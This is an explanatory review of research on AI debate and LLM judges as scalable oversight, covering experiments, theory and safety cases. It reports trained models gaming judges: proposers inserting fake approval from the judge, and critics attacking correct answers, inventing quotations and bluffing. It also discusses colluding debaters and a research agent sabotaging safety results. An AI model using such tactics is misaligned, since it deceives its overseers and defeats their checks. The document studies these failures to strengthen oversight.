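Zhou's most successful defense required the judge to commit to its own answer first, then accept the model's answer only if the two matched. On 128 questions, a judge told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. A judge that had to write down its own answer first accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

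A judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false positive rate can be no higher than its error rate on those questions. Working alone as a judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which would limit its false positive rate to about 7%. The recomputing judge's false positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times this limit, so Zhou concludes that the answer it was shown had influenced its calculations.

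Some of the improvement may come from working through the problem properly, rather than from committing to an answer. The same model got only about 20% of the questions right without its reasoning mode, so a judge that solves 93% of them is evidently doing much more work.

Zhou also trained a model with rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so the training produced no judge hacking, but the model's math accuracy hardly changed.

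The defense depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, September 2026) tested it on small programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the programmer and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The experiment used repeated selection instead of training. In each of 12 rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a hidden set of tests.

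| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited that behavior as a reason to give a perfect score. Having the judge commit to its own program first removed this problem, because that program was correct. On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same flaw matched it. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's program did.

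Gozel recommends having the judge attempt each task first and checking its answers against hidden tests. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the perfect result in the table may have been partly luck. A more capable model is not always the safer judge for a particular task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time and, as an ordinary judge, passed only 4 faulty programs out of 96.

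### The judge's skill and its lead over the model

A judge might resist hacking because it is skilled, or because it is much more capable than the model it supervises. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math with various judges, for 12 combinations. Each judge answered only yes or no, with no reasoning.

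Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. To measure hacking, Wang calculated how much of the available room for error training had filled:

fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR before training) / (1 − FPR before training)

FPR is the judge's false positive rate. The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The table shows seven of the combinations.

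| Judge | Trained model | Judge's AUC at the start | Steps until the fraction reached 0.3 | Average fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
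| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

The size of the judge's lead over the model was not decisive. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison gave the same result. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69), while the correlation with the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30) and could have been due to chance.

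Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. They also leave out the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which a judge supervises a more capable model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and the two were about equally good at the problems.

Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluently written but contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

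None of the 12 combinations raised the trained model's average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points at any stage, and several lowered it sharply. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points when the true answers determined the reward, so the judges limited its improvement. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with the true answers, which suggests its training was too short or too weak to teach it much under any reward.

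### Adding a critic without training

A critic could make judge hacking harder by pointing out errors the judge would miss. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, a cheaper substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the debates. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side used only its most successful arguments.

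If a pool contains *N* solutions and the proposer submits the best of *n* random draws, it submits the solution ranked *r* from the bottom with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

A single draw from a pool of 50 has a 10% chance of being one of the judge's five favorites, while the best of ten draws has a 65% chance. Increasing *n*, the number of draws, therefore imitates more training, and the researchers could vary it separately for the proposer and the critic.

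The experiment used 28 difficult problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

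On programming and the puzzles, debate still did better than a lone proposer with a similar amount of text to think in, so extra reasoning by the proposer did not fully explain the gains. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones barely changed the proposer's accuracy. If this is also true in real training, developers could use a fixed critic, which would remove much of the original reason for training two opponents against each other. But the experiment could not detect small benefits, and a stronger critic may help only after the proposer has learned to fool an ordinary one.

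Selecting the best answer to each question separately also misses an important part of training, which is that a model can learn one trick that works on every question. The judge gave its score in a single step. The critics wrote without private reasoning and sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Critics that learn to win

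In another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own, researchers trained Qwen3-30B on both sides of the debate, proposing and criticizing solutions to competition math problems. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The shorter debates had one critique. The longer ones added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic.

The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher with debate than with a judge alone, but lower than with rewards based on the true answers. In the longer debates, however, the judge's accuracy fell steeply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in its final statement,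 when the proposer could no longer reply.

When the debaters' own model served as judge, the same thing happened more slowly. These early results come from one training run per design, and the researchers had spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for the judge alone.

The critic behaved this way because it earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution and faced no penalty for false accusations. The proposer could still learn because the judge was probably less likely to reject a correct solution than a wrong one. If the critic had won every time, correct and wrong solutions would have earned the same reward, so the proposer could not have learned from them.

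### Training with short critiques

The strongest evidence in favor of training with debate comes from a study Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. They compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards and no critic takes part. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

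The tasks were math problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about 66% of them itself. The proposer solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more than the judge.

For each solution, the researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Both sides could reason privately at length, but the critic lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Only one run, included for comparison, used the true answers in training. The table shows the proposer's accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

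| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Held steady |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the true answers. Its peak was only 2 points higher than that of training with a judge alone. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

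They consider the stability after the peak more important, because a developer who needs an AI judge usually lacks the true answers that would show when to stop training, and may train for too long without noticing. With the judge alone, rewards continued to rise while the proposer's accuracy fell.

The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers also declined steadily when the judge worked alone, but stayed stable for much longer when the judge heard a critic. Without a critic, the proposer increasingly relied on unjustified shortcuts, an authoritative tone, and text imitating comments from the judge or an opponent. This imitation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

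One of these solutions concerned a boss who puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile, in order, during the day. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. Any of the first seven letters may remain, so it got 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is

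Σ C(7, *k*) × (*k* + 2) = 704, for *k* from 0 to 7

The proposer padded its solution with made-up approval from the judge and the critic. The judge repeated the faulty assumption and accepted the answer.

A short critique can prevent this kind of mistake. In another problem, the proposer had to minimize an expression involving three positive ratios. It calculated a lower limit for their sum and assumed that the ratios could reach it. The critic pointed out that the ratios should be the roots of a cubic equation that has only one real root at that limit, so no three ratios could produce the proposer's answer. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the solution.

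Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its most common instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object anyway because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's first answer improves. But they acknowledge that much of what their critics wrote was a superficial attempt to sway the judge.

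### Weaker judges and extra rounds

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge even faster. One critique slowed the decline in the proposer's accuracy, and a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. With both, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge and one critique.

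In early tests with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit, perhaps because one critique was already enough to keep the judge's verdicts stable. Extra rounds also made little difference in most earlier experiments with untrained debaters. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful in training, when a weak judge faces a critic that has learned to mislead it.

The judge made better decisions when it heard both sides, but these debates were not what the researchers had hoped for. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer's rebuttals became aggressive too.

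In a further test, the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer's accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as before. This is a mild test because the proposer was only instructed to mislead. A model that had learned to pursue a different goal might be harder to correct.

### A critic that knows more than it can prove

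In the main experiment, the critic's rewards stopped improving fairly early. To find out why, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the true answers against a fixed proposer. Some critics earned a reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, while others earned one only if they convinced the judge of the correct verdict.

The critics learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge improved slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing them. In either case, a critic that can identify the right verdict may still be unable to get it from the judge. This limits how much debate can gain from more capable critics if the judge stays the same.

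Persuading the judge by means other than sound argument was much easier. In early runs without a word limit, the judge tended to favor longer critiques, so critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of training with debate unless developers restrict the players. Their word limits prevented this, but a 150-word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

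Most of their other attempts to prevent hacking failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Early tests with a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than using no critic, so the researchers concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

This appears to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is enough. The results may differ because a proposer in training has thousands of chances to find what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-ten selection only picks from answers the model could already write. Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills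 are more specific. Best-of-ten selection would not reveal this transfer because it treats each question separately.

### Why the two training studies differ

In both training studies, debate made the proposer more accurate than a judge alone did. They differ mainly in what happened to the judge.

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
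| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens (over 500 words) | 50 to 150 words |
| Final speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there was a rebuttal |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then held steady |
| Judge's verdicts | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and assess most solutions correctly, which they think is why the other team restricted its reasoning. Their own proposer and critic both had more to learn. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so training may reward it mainly for false objections.

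The limit on critiques is probably at least as important. When Kenton and colleagues let their critic write freely, it came to dominate, even though the models and problems were the same as in their successful runs. The Qwen critics had several times as much space and, in the longer debates, a second turn. Speaking last cannot by itself explain the difference, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

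The judges differed too. Llama 3.1 8B is a much weaker model than the debaters it supervised, and it was swayed by the critic's emphatic language. The standard Gemini judge checked solutions step by step, but when the researchers removed its reasoning, its critics also started bluffing. No experiment has tested the differences between the two studies one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

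In theory, an honest debater has a winning strategy under some debate rules, but a model in training may never find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a prover–estimator game, in which one model breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Because two models that already shared a hidden goal could cooperate to fool the judge, Kenton and colleagues recommend starting debate training before a model develops such a goal.

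## What debate needs from its judge to work as oversight

The theory that debate rewards honesty mostly assumes the judge answers the deciding question correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and some kinds do far more damage than others.

### The original argument

Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on three premises:

1. Lying is harder than refuting a lie.
2. If both debaters argue as well as possible, a single line of argument is enough to expose a wrong answer.
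3. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute.

If lying is harder, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can and looking for details that its opponent missed. Irving and colleagues also hoped that models would learn this strategy in training and keep using it. They warned that this might not happen, because models could learn to be honest, forget how to answer a liar, and then lose to one.

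The second premise is that the judge doesn't have to read the full case for an answer, which includes every possible objection, every reply to each objection, and so on, and is far too long for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through these objections and replies. If two strong opponents chose the path, its outcome is evidence about the rest of the case, just as one game between two professional Go players suggests which of them is better.

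Debate works as oversight only if the judge enforces the unnatural rule that a debater who switches arguments loses. In the vacation example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob replies with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. If the judge rewarded Alice for the better suggestion, she would have no reason to start with her best answer.

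Under the third premise, the debate ends when one debater accepts that it can't change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is not enough to end it, since the judge may have felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport. The evidence debaters reveal must also be genuine. For example, two models cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

Irving and colleagues tested debate in a simple setting that meets this condition. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

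But people can find even small questions hard. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of a longer argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### What the complexity theorem proves

Irving and colleagues support the second premise with a theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The more argument this judge hears, the harder the questions it can decide:

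| What the judge hears | Questions it can decide |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P: questions it can answer alone in polynomial time |
| One argument from one model | NP: questions where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check |
| A fixed number of arguments and replies | Levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP |
| A number of arguments that can grow polynomially with the question's length | PSPACE: questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

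PSPACE contains some extremely hard problems, such as finding perfect play in any game with a limited number of turns. Debate reaches this far because the debaters do the searching. If Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", the answer is "yes" when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. In symbols, with *H* as the judge and *q* as the question,

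∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …) = 1

The judge never explores the alternatives. It evaluates *H* once, on the debate that took place.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her split each disputed range in two, then picks the part where her count is wrong.

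| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two parts | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and then tests whether 91 is prime. It isn't, since 91 = 7 × 13, so Bob wins. Each round halves the range, so 300 rounds would settle a dispute about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which no computer could check one by one.

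The theorem makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows the true count in each part. The second is that the judge is right at the last step. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, and if the judge did too, Alice would win with a false count even though Bob's objections were accurate.

### How few human judgments debate needs

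*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) later made the debaters more realistic by limiting the honest debater's computing power. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win with a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The paper also reduced the judge's workload to a fixed number of human judgments, however large the problem is.

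"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every page would be too expensive to repeat throughout training. In a doubly-efficient debate, one model would set out its reasoning in steps, its opponent would point to a faulty step, and people would read only a few sentences.

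In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Their main technique is cross-examination, which has three steps when the answer depends on a circuit of *s* logic gates:

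1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, its two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, and checks that gate.

Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, and the judge reads three more, so

bits read ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. The judge reads 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) and 33 bits for a circuit of a billion. The debate may be enormous, because Alice has to write out the whole computation, but the judge skips nearly all of it.

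This efficiency also makes each judgment more important, because if a verdict depends on one gate or one sentence, a mistake there decides the whole debate. The theory largely leaves such mistakes out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as a function that gives a fixed yes or no to every question. *Human-LLM Deliberation* points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. These analyses therefore guarantee a verdict that agrees with human judgment, including any errors people would make even after long reflection.

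### Random and systematic errors

Two judges can have the same average accuracy but different patterns of error. A noisy judge has a 90% chance of being right on every question, while a judge with a blind spot is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%.

| | Noisy judge | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the honest side wins outside the blind spot | 90% | 100% |
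| Chance that the honest side wins inside the blind spot | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three verdicts on each question | 97.2% | 90% |
| What training rewards | Honesty on every question | Honesty on 90% of questions, lying on 10% |

With the noisy judge, the honest side wins nine times as often as the dishonest side on every question, so training a model to win also trains it to be honest. On questions in the other judge's blind spot, the dishonest side always wins, and asking the judge again produces the same wrong verdict. Judge hacking in training experiments results from blind-spot errors like these.

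The blind spot may also matter in far more than 10% of debates, because debaters influence which question comes last. Alice could have hidden her extra prime anywhere between 1 and 100. If the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime, she will put it there. Suppose a dishonest debater has ten ways to argue for a wrong answer, each leading to a different final question, and each question has a 10% chance of falling in the blind spot. The chance that at least one of them does is

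1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

With 50 ways to argue, it is 99.5%. A skilled honest opponent would try to steer the debate away from the blind spot, so the real figure depends on which debater controls the path of the argument. Neither debater gains by steering with the noisy judge, because that judge is equally reliable everywhere.

A judge therefore needs to be right more often than wrong on every question the debaters can steer it toward, but its average accuracy doesn't have to be very high. In principle, even a judge who was right 51% of the time on every question would reward honesty. But honesty would win only 2 percentage points more often than lying, so a model would need thousands of times as many verdicts to learn the difference as it would with the noisy judge.

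Most debate experiments measure accuracy on a sample of questions, which is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of judge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results measure average performance rather than performance on the worst claims a debater could steer toward.

### Evidence of systematic error in human judges

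*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for exploitable errors. In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four human tendencies: giving too much weight to early information, overlooking logical fallacies, trusting technical jargon, and preferring longer arguments. Half of the rewritten speeches accused the culprit and half accused the innocent suspect.

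Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side were less likely than the others to choose it (48% compared with 63%).

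This shift has a consistent direction, so adding more judges would not cancel it out. It makes lying the better strategy only when the debate is close. If people would otherwise choose the true culprit 80% of the time, losing 8.6 points still leaves them choosing correctly about 71% of the time. If they would otherwise be right 55% of the time, the same loss brings them down to about 46%, and the liar wins more often than not.

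Liu and colleagues probably measured a larger effect than ordinary rhetoric would have, because they kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it. But the debaters were following instructions, and a model trained against human verdicts might find better techniques. People were also right more often when the correct side spoke first (63% compared with 41%). However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so the difference may come from the stories themselves.

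### Allowing for systematic error

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked on debate rules that tolerate some systematic human error. One of its posts, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, *ε*, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can also overrule the human answers to some questions, up to a share *ε* of the total.

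If Alice's case depends on a single human judgment, Bob can overrule it and win. She wins only if her conclusion would survive any set of human errors up to size *ε*, for instance because several separate lines of evidence support it. A false claim therefore can't win because of a blind spot in the judge no larger than *ε*. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

How often people are right depends on which questions are counted, and choosing those questions is difficult. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters might end most of their arguments on questions from that 1%. Developers can observe which questions debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that human answers to those questions are mostly right.

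A commenter on the post argued that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could overrule every relevant one and defeat a true statement. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure *ε* without knowing the true answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger teams that have more time and expertise. Another was to raise *ε* until debate stops being useful, then lower it slightly, which sets the limit by what is practical rather than what is safe.

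Juries are another possible defense. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer toward a judge's blind spots and proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Suppose three judges each have a blind spot covering a tenth of questions, and the blind spots are independent of each other. A majority is wrong only when a question falls in at least two of them:

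3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With a jury of three judges, a debater with ten ways to argue would find a blind spot about 25% of the time instead of 65%. The debater could still exploit the jury's remaining 2.8% error rate, and if all three judges have the same blind spots, the jury is no better than one judge.

As Voudouris warns, a jury can also amplify a shared bias. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right on some question, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. Model judges often share their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tried ten three-judge juries drawn from its five best models, and the best jury was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

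Voudouris, Witte and Akata developed the argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, that paper leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether a jury should include both people and AI systems. Carro and colleagues' panel experiments offer early evidence on all four questions, but the debaters in them were not searching for the jury's shared errors.

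### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a perfect judge needs someone to point out the flaw in a dishonest debater's argument. In 2020, Barnes described a serious obstacle to this, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob can show with a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't give him the number's factors. Alice divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the number is the product of two large primes that he can't find, only one range contains a factor, and he has little chance of picking it. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so the judge can't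 find out by questioning her.

In this case Bob could win by explaining the test, but an honest debater won't always have a simple alternative. Changing the rules doesn't solve the problem. If Bob loses whenever he can't locate the flaw, dishonest debaters can win with long arguments. If the judge ignores every argument long enough to hide a flaw, honest debaters can't defend true answers that need arguments of that length. The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails here, even though Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false.

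Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem for some tasks. When both debaters follow the same explicit procedure, the honest one can carry it out and find where its opponent's version differs. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the models to produce reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time and care. A model may be right for reasons it cannot set out this way, such as intuition learned from vast amounts of data. Debaters could instead break a hard claim into smaller claims of their own choosing, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that natural attempts to do this bring the problem back.

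### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a response. Guan and Hou describe it as a repeated cycle:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the cycle repeats with that claim.
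4. When a claim is simple enough to check, a trusted judge decides whether it is true.

The estimator can doubt the prover's conclusion without identifying a flawed step. Suppose the prover gives 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is will struggle to find a step where 99.9% is clearly wrong.

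The same arithmetic explains one of the method's main conditions, which is that its guarantees apply only to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in the probability given to each step. If the estimator had given each step 99.99% instead, the chance that all were true would have been about 90%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step would have made a doubtful conclusion likely, and no estimator can be that precise. An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument for its answer, and some true answers may not have one.

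The method also assumes that the estimator's probabilities are accurate, that both models play close to their best strategies, and that the judge is right about the final simple claim. Guan and Hou tested whether small models could learn to meet the first two conditions. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories and used larger commercial models as the final judge. The estimator learned to predict the judge's verdicts, and the prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes.

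Neither model learned much. The estimator's predictions remained erratic, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a published example, its estimates were close to 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so the final verdicts were also a poor guide to whether the original answer was correct.

This is only weak evidence that training cannot reach the honest strategy. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment could not show whether the game rewards honesty. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and did not measure obfuscation, so whether the method achieves its main purpose remains untested.

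### What a safety case would require

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

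1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The judge matters most for the second claim. Doing well at debate is a sign of honesty only if the judge's errors don't give dishonest arguments a reliable way to win. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post on human error, the institute's own sketch identifies systematic human error as a weak point.

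The fourth claim means the judge doesn't have to be perfect. Scattered mistakes may do little harm in a large research project, since later work can expose many of them. A blind spot is more dangerous because the false results would cluster on one kind of question. If those questions were about whether safety tests are sound, the agent could be honest in almost all of its work and still mislead its developers where it matters most.

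A judge may also become less reliable as the debaters become more capable. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap in general ability between the overseer and the system it supervises. They measured ability with Elo ratings and compared debate with three other oversight games, in which the overseer had to detect deception, find hidden flaws in code or prevent a harmful plan. They also calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each supervising a slightly stronger system.

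With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These rates are averages, so they don't show whether the failures were scattered or were concentrated in particular questions that a more capable system could learn to seek out.
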